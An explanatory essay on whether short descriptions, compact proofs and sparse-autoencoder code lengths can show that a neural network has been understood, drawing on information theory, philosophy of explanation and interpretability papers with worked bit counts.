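# Compression, Description Length and Proof Length as Tests of Whether a Neural Network Has Been Explained

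## What a network is and how the length of a description is measured

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside an artificial neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. They need a way to tell a real explanation from one that only sounds plausible, and some proposals use length as the test. Under these proposals, someone has explained a network when they have a description of it that is much shorter than the network itself, or a proof or estimate of its performance that takes less computation than running it on every input. The measuring tools come from information theory and statistics and predate these networks by decades.

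### Networks, weights and loss

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns another. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that multiply and combine the input as it passes through. Two networks with the same layout can compute different functions because each has its own weights. The input x changes with every use, but the weights w stay fixed after training and completely determine the function f(x; w). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which small processing units called neurons sit in layers, each weight sets the strength of one connection between neurons, and each layer works on the results of the layer before. An image classifier might detect edges in its first layers and combine them into faces in later ones. These intermediate results are called activations, and each new input produces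 a new set.

Training sets a network's weights. It runs the network on examples, measures how badly it did with a single number, the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, many times over. The result is a long file of numbers that lets the network do the task but doesn't explain how. Networks with similar training and similar performance can still have significantly different weights, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small networks from different random starting points to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

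Those 151 networks are miniature transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, here, numbers) and keeps a running set of activations for each position in the sequence. Attention moves information from one position to another, and the weights determine how much each position takes from itself and from each earlier position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the other layers as applying the same map to every position separately.

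### Bits, codes and probability

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) uses the logarithm of the number of possible messages as the natural measure of information, so a choice among 64 equally likely numbers takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. When some messages are likelier than others, a sender can use fewer bits on average by giving the likelier ones shorter codes. Morse code already did this with English letters, using a single dot for E, the most common, and longer sequences for Q, X and Z.

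A code is an agreed table for turning messages into strings of 0s and 1s. Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 10 and *c* is 11. The receiver can decode any run of symbols without commas, since no codeword is the beginning of another. If *c* were 01 instead, the string 010 could mean "ab" or "ca". Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses only unambiguous codes. In such a code, giving *a* the codeword 0 uses up every string that starts with 0, which is half of all strings. A codeword of length L uses up a fraction 2^(−L), and the fractions cannot add up to more than 1.

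Probabilities obey the same constraint, and that is why codes and probabilities are interchangeable. Any code with lengths L(x) corresponds to a probability distribution P(x) = 2^(−L(x)). In the other direction, if messages really do arrive with probabilities P(x), the code with the shortest average length has

L(x) = −log₂ P(x).

An ideal code uses 1 bit for a message with probability 1/2 and about 10 bits for one with probability 1/1,000. The code for a, b and c above is ideal when a occurs half the time and b and c each occur a quarter of the time. It then averages 1.5 bits per symbol, compared with 2 for a code that gives every symbol the same length.

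This makes the loss of a language model a length too. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its training loss is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use exactly this reading. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1/8, that token costs 3 bits. (Training software usually works in natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

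### The two-part code

A receiver can only decode such a message if they have the model. So the sender has to pay for that as well, and the full bill is a two-part code:

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to send the model, or hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to send the data once the receiver has it. The minimum description length (MDL) principle prefers the hypothesis that makes this sum smallest. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) surveys what has become of it since.

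Grünwald's example is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. A sender can transmit every landing time in full, or send the coefficients of Newton's law, the heights, and the small deviations of the measured times from the law's predictions, which take far fewer digits than the times themselves. A more complicated curve could pass through every point, but its coefficients would take about as many digits as the data. Minimizing the total length therefore favors a curve that is fairly simple and fits fairly well.

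A code designed to exploit patterns in data can produce a longer message than sending the data directly. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, imagine a sender and a receiver who both have weather records for 14 Saturday mornings, but only the sender knows which mornings suited some activity. Sending the missing column directly takes 14 bits. Their alternative code sends the number of suitable mornings, nine, and then identifies which of the 2,002 possible arrangements of nine among 14 occurred. This takes log₂ 15 + log₂ 2,002 = 14.874 bits, slightly more than sending the column directly. The same code saves many bits when suitable mornings are rare.

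For a network, the hypothesis is the weights and the second part is the loss summed over the data. Urdshals and colleagues note that a network can reach the same loss by memorising its training data, which uses a relatively large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses few. The loss alone cannot separate the two cases, but the description length of the weights can if there is a sensible way to measure it.

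### The shortest program

The length of a description depends on which code the two parties agreed on. Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to remove that dependence by allowing every code at once. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and halts. Ten thousand 1s in a row have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. The first ten thousand digits of π look random, but they also have low complexity because a short program can compute them.

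The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program for a string x by at most a constant that does not depend on x. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains why using Java and LISP. A LISP programmer can print x by sending a Java compiler written in LISP, followed by the shortest Java program for x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most the size of the compiler, and the same argument works in the other direction. The constant is negligible for very long strings, but it may not be for short ones, since a compiler can easily be longer than the string itself.

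No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, find the first one with complexity of at least a million bits, and print it. This second program needs some fixed number of bits, say 10,000, plus about 40 bits to write down "a million" in decodable form. It would therefore be a 10,040-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, people use an ordinary compressor such as gzip, which gives an upper bound on K but no indication of how far K is below that bound.

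Compressing a string by many bits can be evidence that it was not generated at random. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and far fewer short descriptions, so a code can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of the strings by more than k bits. The chance that it shortens a randomly generated string by more than 20 bits is therefore less than one in a million. This holds only if the sender fixes the code before seeing the data, because afterwards anyone can design a code in which the observed string is "1".

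### The larger of two numbers

The function that returns the larger of two whole numbers from 0 to 63 is small enough to write out in full. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, and each answer takes 6 bits, so a lookup table (a list of inputs and their outputs, with no rule connecting them) takes 24,576 bits if the sender and receiver both know the order of the pairs. Someone who notices only that swapping the two numbers doesn't change the answer can send 2,080 entries, or 12,480 bits. Someone who sees the whole pattern can send "max(a,b)", which is eight characters, or 64 bits at 8 bits each. A complete program, with loops and a print statement, is a line or two long and takes about 440 bits.

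If k of the answers in the table are changed, the sender can still use the rule by adding a list of exceptions. A simple list gives the number of exceptions (12 bits) and then, for each one, its place in the table (12 bits) and its actual value (6 bits). The total, including the rule, is 76 + 18k bits, which is less than the 24,576 bits of the full table for up to 1,361 exceptions, about a third of the entries. Quinlan and Rivest's exception code uses fewer bits because it sends the places as a single choice among all sets of k places, and each value needs only log₂ 63 bits, since it cannot be the rule's answer.

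| Exceptions | Rule plus list, places sent one by one | Rule plus list, places sent as a set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 bits | 76 bits |
| 100 | 1,876 bits | 1,347 bits |
| 1,000 | 18,076 bits | 9,332 bits |
| 2,048 | 36,940 bits | 16,407 bits |

With the better code, a rule that is wrong on half of all inputs still saves a third of the lookup table's length. A rule that is wrong on nine inputs in ten saves about 550 bits, because guessing would be right only once in 64. Beating the lookup table is therefore very easy. Under MDL, the best description is the shortest one available, and it is much harder to be confident of having found that.

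Exceptions can also follow a pattern. Suppose the spoiled table gives 0 whenever both numbers are below 7. That makes 48 entries wrong, and listing them one by one takes 864 bits. Adding a 20-character condition to the rule covers them all and takes 160 bits. People studying real networks constantly have to ask whether leftover errors are noise or a second rule that nobody has spotted yet.

The networks of Gross and colleagues take four numbers as input, and here the descriptions differ widely in length. The lookup table has 64⁴ entries and needs about 100 million bits. The network has 8,320 weights, or 266,240 bits at 32 bits a weight. The rule is still one line. But a network with the average accuracy of 99.92% gets around 13,400 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong, and listing those errors takes about 400,000 bits the simple way and just under 240,000 the better way. So an exact description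 of what the network does, built from a nearly perfect rule, is roughly as long as the weights, unless the errors have some pattern.

### Four things to describe

Much of the disagreement about length tests comes from people describing different things. They may be describing a network's weights, activations, input-output behaviour or computation, and there may be other options. The weights are a finite list of numbers that determines the other three, though not in a form that anyone can read. The activations are a separate list for every input, so a description of them grows with the data. The input-output behaviour is a lookup table that gives the output for each input. The computation is the series of steps that leads from input to output. The formula "max(a,b)" describes the behaviour of a network that picks the larger of two numbers, but not its computation. Gross and colleagues found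 that their networks, trained to pick the largest number in a list, attend far more to larger numbers and then copy what they attend to. This account would be false of a network that stored its answers one by one, even if it had the same behaviour.

Some tests apply to a network's activations and others to its weights. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) count the bits needed to send activations using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits the weights into components and looks for the split that gives the shortest description of the components each input uses. Urdshals and colleagues test how far the weights can be compressed and compare the result with the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of weight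 settings within an allowed extra loss shrinks as that allowance is reduced.

Other tests measure how much less work it takes to establish a network's performance once its computation is understood. Gross and colleagues look for compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy in far fewer steps than checking every input. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes surprise accounting, which adds the length of an explanation in bits to the bits of surprise that remain once the explanation is given. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's outputs from its structure better than random sampling can. This last test does not require brevity, so the explanation can be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person, as long as an algorithm can use it.

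## The argument that to understand something is to compress it

Newton's law replaces a long table of falling times with a short formula, and most people would say that it also explains the table. Several philosophers have argued that these are the same achievement. Applied to neural networks, their argument goes like this:

1. People understand a subject better when they can derive what they know about it from fewer independent facts.
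2. Fewer independent facts make a shorter description.
3. So if two descriptions of a network are both faithful to it, the shorter one shows more understanding.

No single author defends all of this in exactly this form, and the philosophers who come closest attach conditions that matter a good deal.

### From fewer facts to fewer bits

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argues that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept without explanation, "other things equal". His example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can derive from it the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If that were all, Friedman argues, they would only have replaced one unexplained fact with another. But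 the same laws of mechanics also yield the rate at which gases diffuse, the orbits of the planets and the fall of bodies near the Earth. On his account, the basic facts can be as strange as those of quantum mechanics, because understanding depends on how much else follows from them.

Laws are hard to count, because anyone can join four of them with the word "and" and call the result one law. Friedman counts a law as several if it splits into parts that people could have separate grounds for accepting, though he admits that he has nothing very illuminating to say about what separate grounds are. Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, counts patterns of argument instead. Scientists explain many things by filling in the same template with different particulars, and the best set yields the most conclusions from the fewest templates. Counting templates has a similar problem, because the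 single template "P, therefore P" yields every accepted statement. Kitcher excludes it because a template that accepts any sentence puts no constraint on what it explains.

Measuring unification by length in bits rules out both tricks, which is a good reason to do it. Four laws joined by "and" take about as many bits as the four laws stated separately. "P, therefore P" is short, but the sender must still transmit every fact in full to fill the template, so the two-part total is no smaller than sending the facts alone.

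Reducing the number of basic facts does not always make a description shorter. Logicians can replace "not", "and" and "or" with one connective, the Sheffer stroke, where p|q means "not both p and q". But "p or q" then becomes (p|p)|(q|q), and people find the system much harder to understand. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) discusses this case, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised against unification theories. To succeed, the argument has to measure compression in bits from the start, rather than by counting basic facts.

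### Patterns that nobody has noticed

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks in what sense beliefs are real, starting with the simpler case of pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Each picture starts as five black bars, and a program adds noise. Sending the dots one at a time takes 900 bits. A sender can instead state the rule ("ten black, ten white", and so on) and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

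Suppose noise flips a quarter of the dots. Listing the 225 exceptions one by one takes 10 bits each, or 2,250 bits. That is more than the 900 bits needed to send every dot directly, so by this code there is no pattern. Specifying which set of 225 dots flipped takes about 735 bits, including the number of exceptions. That leaves 165 bits for the rule, enough for about 20 characters. By this second code the bars are still a pattern, but just barely, and someone who knew only the first code would have concluded that there was none.

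Dennett's test determines whether a pattern exists, but not whether anyone understands it. Under Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from an accurate, shorter description held in mind. He measures the description's length with the two-part code. Right after cramming for an exam, his students might be able to recite more facts about logic than he can, including a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he never memorized. But he can rebuild the proof from a few rules, and he argues that understanding consists of this ability. He acknowledges that his evidence is mostly his own intuitions about such cases.

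Many compressions don't count as understanding under this definition. A student could notice a run of similar symbols in a proof, store a quick rule for that run and memorize the rest. The student would have less to remember but, Wilkenfeld says, would understand the proof no better.

Wilkenfeld also accepts an awkward result about 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial that fits them closely can be a shorter description than the quadratic plus a precise error for each point. In that case, he concedes, the polynomial gives more understanding to someone who wants to understand only those 22 points. The quadratic is better for predicting new points. Anyone describing a network faces the same choice, because the shortest description of its behavior on a fixed set of inputs may predict its behavior on other inputs poorly.

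### A smaller file

Each of the miniature transformers that pick the largest of four numbers takes up 266,240 bits at 32 bits per weight. An engineer can shrink this to 33,280 bits by rounding every weight to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits. Engineers routinely do this with large networks to make them cheaper to run, and often lose little accuracy. If the same is true here, the engineer has learned that the network doesn't need the finer digits, but nothing new about how it finds the largest number.

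Zipping the file raises the same problem, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reply that explanations are the particular compressions that help people understand. That is probably true, but it can't define understanding because it relies on that concept.

They also require an explanation to be faithful to the steps of the computation, meaning that the intermediate values it gives at each layer should closely match the network's own activations. This rules out explanations that match only the network's outputs. But the 4-bit network meets the condition almost perfectly, because its intermediate values are the original ones with small rounding errors. It is shorter than the original and faithful in this strict sense, yet nobody understands it any better than the original, so the argument's conclusion is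 false as it stands.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reject the 4-bit network as an explanation. They want explanations that describe the algorithm in enough detail for someone to turn them into a working program, and they set aside the level of matrix multiplications, where researchers already know everything. The 4-bit network belongs to that lower level. But this condition restricts the kind of description, not its length.

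### The script that made the network

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without using human games. A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity, points out that a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed (the number that fixes every random choice in training), is in principle enough to reproduce it. The Kolmogorov complexity of AlphaZero's weights is therefore tiny. Yet someone who has read the program and knows the seed cannot say why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. Dennett mentions a simpler example, the "random" number generator in a computer. It is a short subroutine, and anyone who has it can reproduce an endless stream of digits that look patternless.

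Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think the training recipe is the right short description, at least for now. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and students learn to understand those lines. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation of the trained network, but they still can't say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording hold that meaningful understanding has so far required compactness, and that the recipe is the compact description people have. People who understand the recipe can also vary it to solve new problems.

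They doubt that trained networks have anything comparable. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. Go needs so many rules that nobody knows the number, and any small set leaves out a great deal about how to play better. They also report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, below about 100,000 weights, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed networks. So they don't think a shorter list of weights is a better explanation. They allow that someone may one day find a compact way to describe what a trained network does, perhaps in a language in which people could write such networks directly.

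The recipe is short only if the receiver already has the training data. AlphaZero is unusual because it generated its own. The roughly 1.2 million training photographs in ImageNet take up more than 100 gigabytes, while AlexNet, a network trained on them, has about 60 million weights, or 0.24 gigabytes. Sending the weights would therefore take far fewer bits than sending the recipe with its data. Lillicrap and Kording effectively accept this, since they divide the description into compact principles and data that nobody can compress much.

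Even when the recipe is short, it tells people where the weights came from, and they usually want to know how the network uses them. Wilkenfeld says that scientists who know only which button launches a prediction program don't understand much about the subject, because the program does the work. Running a training script with its seed is like pressing that button. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that what needs explaining is the structure that emerged in training, rather than the design that programmers chose beforehand. Their example is CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. It will classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing did not reveal this weakness in advance, but it became easy to explain once researchers found neurons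 in the trained network that respond to both images and text. Someone with only the recipe might have suspected such a weakness, since the training paired pictures with words, but they would have been guessing.

### Programs between the script and the weights

The same ARC researcher suggests that perhaps a series of programs conveys AlphaZero's structure, starting with the short script, each longer and faster than the last. The formal version uses a variant of Kolmogorov complexity with a time limit, K^t(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. With a generous limit, the shortest program for AlphaZero's weights may be the script, which repeats all of training. With a very tight limit, the program may have to contain the weights more or less as they are. With a limit in between, the program can't repeat all of training, so it has to include some of what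 training found.

Tic-tac-toe shows why this is attractive, although the programs here choose moves and don't print weights. A very short program can contain the rules of the game and search every possible continuation before each move. A table of every position with its best move needs no search, but it is long. A program that spells out the three rules for unbeatable play falls between them. It may be a little longer than the search program, but it is much faster. Most people would call that program the explanation, though it is neither the shortest nor the fastest.

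This is a conjecture about trained networks, and its author describes this part of ARC's research as full of half-baked thoughts. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. It's also unclear whether the intermediate programs would always be readable, or whether there would be only one sensible series of them. Still, the proposal explains what is wrong with the training script using only length and running time. The script can be short without containing anything AlphaZero learned because it leaves nearly all the computation to be done when it runs.

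### Simplicity among other virtues

Sometimes two short explanations compete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two groups whose explanations of how a network performs the same task contradicted each other, though both appeared valid. To choose between such rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science for explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They require any explanation of a network to make testable predictions and identify a chain of causes inside it. Among explanations that do, they give the most weight to simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. They also consider accuracy, consistency, unification and appeal to general laws.

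Researchers have at least three ways to measure how simple an explanation is. They can count the entities in it, count the bits needed to state it, or find the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures may rank two explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which one suits interpretability.

Their definition of "hard to vary" brings description length back in. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit raises

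log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is its complexity. With the sign flipped and everything in bits, this is the two-part code again. A hard-to-vary explanation is therefore one where no small edit makes the whole message shorter. They also put Friedman's idea into bits. They compare the probability that an explanation gives to all the observations together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each one alone, and take the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose an explanation leaves each of two outcomes at 50% but implies that they always agree. It gives the pair that actually occurred a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4, and so it gains one bit for connecting them.

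Other virtues on the list have little to do with length, and they help show what the hard cases lack. The training script does not identify the causes inside the finished network that lead from input to output. The 4-bit network preserves those causes, but as an explanation it uses no general law and gives no basis for predictions about other networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rated four interpretability methods against their list and found compact proofs promising because they take many of the virtues into account. The ratings are their own judgments, and someone who weighted the virtues differently could rank the methods differently.

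### What shortness can still show

Wilkenfeld points out that minds are limited, so whatever a person holds in mind about something vastly complicated has to be simpler than the thing itself. This makes shortness necessary for a person to understand a large network, but the argument doesn't apply to small networks or to explanations that only an algorithm has to use. At 8 bits a character, the 4-bit miniature transformer is as long as 4,160 characters of English, or about a page and a half, and a careful explanation of it could easily be longer. Some understanding also involves no compression at all. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he was late because a meeting ran long, and he claims only that his spouse, who can infer more from the same fact, understands it better than she does.

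Shortness is more useful as evidence. If people fixed the code in advance, an accurate description that is much shorter than the network is a strong reason to think there is a real pattern, though it may not be the one they were looking for. The 4-bit network is evidence that the fine digits don't matter, and AlphaZero's script is evidence that a simple process produced the weights. A short description is evidence about how a network computes only if it describes the computation, and its length can't establish that.

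Shortness is easiest to defend as a tie-breaker, which is roughly what Friedman's "other things equal" allows. If two accounts match a network's intermediate steps equally well and let people answer the same questions, the shorter one contains less that might be there by accident. But exact ties are rare. Explanations of real networks usually give up some accuracy to be brief, so the choice is between a shorter account and a more accurate one. Under the two-part code, an extra bit of explanation is worth adding if it saves more than one bit of error. That rule is right for someone who wants to transmit the network's behavior in as few bits as possible, but it is much less clear that it is right for someone who wants to know what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

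## Sparse dictionaries as short codes for activations

Activations are easy to collect by running a language model on some text and recording the numbers at one layer. GPT-2 small produces 768 of them per token at each layer. They are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One hypothesis is that the network represents far more than 768 concepts, each as its own direction in activation space. This can work if only a few concepts are present at once, in which case a list of those concepts should be a shorter description than the activations themselves.

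### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on recorded activations to find such a list. It has two parts:

1. The encoder takes the activations x and computes z = σ(Wx + b), where the function σ sets most of the results to zero. There is one number in z for each entry in the dictionary.
2. The decoder adds up the entries, each multiplied by its number in z. Every entry is a direction, which for GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers.

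The sum x̂ approximates x. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z), where S is a penalty that grows as more entries of z are active and λ is its weight. Some designs have no penalty and keep only the k largest entries. L0 is the average number of active entries. After training, researchers look at the text on which an entry is active and try to name what it responds to.

Training therefore balances reconstruction error against the number of active entries. Researchers use that number as a stand-in for interpretability, which is hard to measure during training.

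### Sending GPT-2's activations

Ayonrinde and colleagues measure a code by its length in bits instead of its number of active entries. They use a two-part code in which the dictionary is the hypothesis. The sender transmits the dictionary first, then only the active entries and their strengths for each token. The receiver multiplies each entry by its strength and adds the results to recover the activations within an agreed tolerance.

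Identifying one entry out of D takes log₂ D bits, and its strength takes B bits. The description length per token is therefore at most about

DL = L0 (B + log₂ D).

Their example is an open-source dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 25,000 entries, of which about 65 are active on each token. Each active entry takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

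At the other extreme, the dictionary could have one entry for every possible input. Inputs are 128 tokens long and GPT-2 has 50,257 different tokens, so D is 50,257¹²⁸, and only one entry is active for each input. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but its formula gives 7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 2,006. Multiplying the 7 by the rest gives 13,993, so the printed figure appears to come from multiplying where the formula adds. The ordinary dictionary's code is still shorter, but by 30%, not the factor of ten that the printed figure implies. The extreme dictionary's code is also shorter than that of the raw activations, but its size rules it out, since it would have more than 10⁶⁰⁰ entries.

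Two other adjustments matter more. First, the bound assumes the 65 entries are listed one by one, and sending them as a single choice among all sets of 65 saves about 300 bits. Second, the dictionary accounts for only 93% of the variance in the activations, which is why Ayonrinde and colleagues call their comparison slightly unfair. If a 7% error is acceptable, the raw activations don't need 7 bits each either. In the worst case, where all 768 are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, an ideal code needs ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits, for each.

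| What the sender transmits for each token | Bits | Variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 activations at 7 bits | 5,376 | almost none |
| All 768 activations, ideal code, worst case | about 1,470 | 7% |
| 65 of 25,000 entries, listed one by one | 1,405 | 7% |
| 65 of 25,000 entries, sent as a set | about 1,100 | 7% |
| One entry per possible input | 2,006 | none |

Most of the apparent fourfold saving therefore comes from accepting some error rather than from the sparse dictionary. This comparison slightly understates the dictionary's contribution, because ideal codes are hard to build. But real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so they take fewer bits to send than the worst case.

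The sender also has to transmit the dictionary. Its 25,000 entries have 768 numbers each, which at 7 bits a number comes to about 134 million bits. The code saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending raw activations at full precision, so the savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. Compared with the ideal code, it saves roughly 370 bits per token, and the savings take around 360,000 tokens to exceed the dictionary's size. Researchers usually train these dictionaries on a hundred million tokens or more, so the dictionary's size is small relative to the savings in both comparisons, but it matters on small datasets.

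### Why the sparsest code is not the shortest

If researchers judge dictionaries only by error and L0, larger ones tend to look better because their entries are more specialized, so fewer are active at once. This leads to feature splitting, where one entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. Some of the new entries mark useful distinctions, but others are redundant, such as dozens of separate entries for the letter "P" in different contexts.

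Ayonrinde and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two concepts, A and B, that are each either present or absent. One dictionary has an entry for each concept. The other has three entries, for "A without B", "B without A" and "both", and uses at most one at a time. Both reconstruct the activations equally well. The three-entry dictionary always has the lower L0, because when both concepts are present it uses one entry and the other dictionary uses two.

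To get the length in bits, they code each entry separately. An entry that is active with probability p costs on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. The two-entry dictionary costs H(p_A) + H(p_B). The three-entry one costs H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB), where p_AB is the probability that both concepts are present. Suppose each concept is present on 10% of inputs:

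| | Both present on 1% of inputs | Both present on 8% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average active entries, two-entry dictionary | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average active entries, three-entry dictionary | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits, two-entry dictionary | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Bits, three-entry dictionary | 0.954 | 0.685 |

In the first column, the concepts are independent, and splitting lowers L0 but makes the message longer. In the second, they usually occur together, and an entry for the pair shortens the message. With these numbers, the two codes give messages of equal length when both concepts are present on about one input in 40.

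They also tried the method on real data, using MNIST images of handwritten digits in place of activations. They trained autoencoders of many widths and L0 values, kept those that reached the same error, and rounded the strengths to about 5 bits, as far as they could without noticeably raising the error. Then they added up the entropies of the entries to get the code length. Narrow dictionaries with many active entries had long codes because many strengths had to be recorded, and their entries looked like small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries had few active entries but needed many bits to identify them, and their entries looked almost like whole digits copied from the data. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest code, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

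This is the best evidence that the shortest code is also one that people find sensible, but it comes from a single small dataset, and the entries were judged by eye. The code length also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which are harder to ignore here. A dictionary of 1,000 entries, each with 784 pixels at 5 bits, adds about 65 bits per image when spread over the 60,000 training images. Including these bits would favor narrower dictionaries, though probably not by enough to turn strokes into fragments.

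### Entries that people can understand one at a time

The sender can use a much shorter code for GPT-2's activations by giving the friend GPT-2 itself and then transmitting the text. Each token takes at most log₂ 50,257, or 15.6 bits, and the friend runs the network to get every activation exactly. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, or 4 billion bits at 32 bits a weight, so after about three million tokens this method takes fewer bits in total than the dictionary with 25,000 entries. But the friend learns nothing about what the activations mean. As with AlphaZero's training script, the description is short because the receiver does all the computation.

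Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out decoders like this by adding a second requirement, which they call independent additivity. The explanation of several active entries together has to be approximately the sum of the explanations of each one:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

They require independent additivity because an autoencoder is supposed to give explanations that people can understand, and people can't keep track of thousands of interactions. A dictionary with 25,000 entries has about 312 million pairs of entries, before counting larger groups. If the meaning of each entry depended on the others, nobody could learn what any of them meant. With independent additivity, someone can study one entry, or change its strength and watch the effect, without checking what else is active.

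Every decoder that just adds up its entries meets this requirement, but GPT-2 used as a decoder does not. Raw activations also meet it, so additivity without shortness is not enough either. The requirement still allows some structure among entries. For example, an entry for "bird" might be available only when the entry for "animal" is active. If half of all inputs involve an animal and half of those involve a bird, sending "animal" first, and then "bird" only when "animal" is active, takes 1.5 bits on average. Separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits, even though fewer of them are active on average. People can understand each such family of entries as a unit.

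Even though the decoder adds entries together, each entry may not have one stable meaning. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026) argue that an entry's meaning often depends on which others are active, and that studying entries one by one hides this. Feature splitting is one of their examples. An entry for "animal" means "animal other than a bird" once the dictionary has a separate entry for birds.

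A short code does not guarantee one concept per entry either. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, consider a dictionary with room for two entries and a world with three concepts, i, j and k. The dictionary can have separate entries for j and k and ignore i, or it can merge i and j into one entry. They prove that merging gives less error exactly when i and j occur together more often than j occurs without i. The proof assumes on-or-off concepts whose directions are at right angles, so it shows why merging happens but not how often it happens in real networks. The result agrees with the right-hand column above, where the shortest code has an entry for the pair. If two concepts nearly always occur together, a merged entry may explain the usual inputs well, but it is a poor explanation of the rare inputs where only one occurs,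 and those may be the inputs someone cares about.

### Dictionaries for random networks

A more basic objection is that the code may describe the text rather than the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights, which cannot do anything useful with language. For 100 entries in each dictionary, they had a language model describe what the entry responded to, then scored how well the description predicted where the entry was active.

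The random copies of the larger models scored about as well as the trained ones, and in many settings the reconstruction error was similar. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a fresh random code every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random models was wider for smaller models.

Heap and colleagues did not calculate description lengths, but their setup nearly determines them. Every dictionary had 32 active entries per token and 64 times as many entries as the layer had activations. In the largest model, the layer had 4,096 activations and the dictionary had 262,144 entries, so at 7 bits per strength the bound is 32 × (7 + 18) = 800 bits per token for both the trained and the untrained network. When the errors are also similar, the two networks get nearly the same score on the length test.

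They suggest two possible reasons. Each piece of text may already involve only a few of a very large number of concepts, and multiplying by random weights preserves that structure. Random networks may also make activations sparser. They found some evidence for both in toy examples but did not settle which matters more.

They do not conclude that dictionaries miss what the network learned in training, because a random network still carries out a simple computation, which a dictionary could be describing faithfully. They also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens, which the scores did not capture. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the entries there stood for more abstract concepts. In the random networks, entries at every layer mostly responded to one token or a few. So a short code for activations shows that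 the activations have a pattern, but telling how much of that pattern comes from training requires a comparison with a random network.

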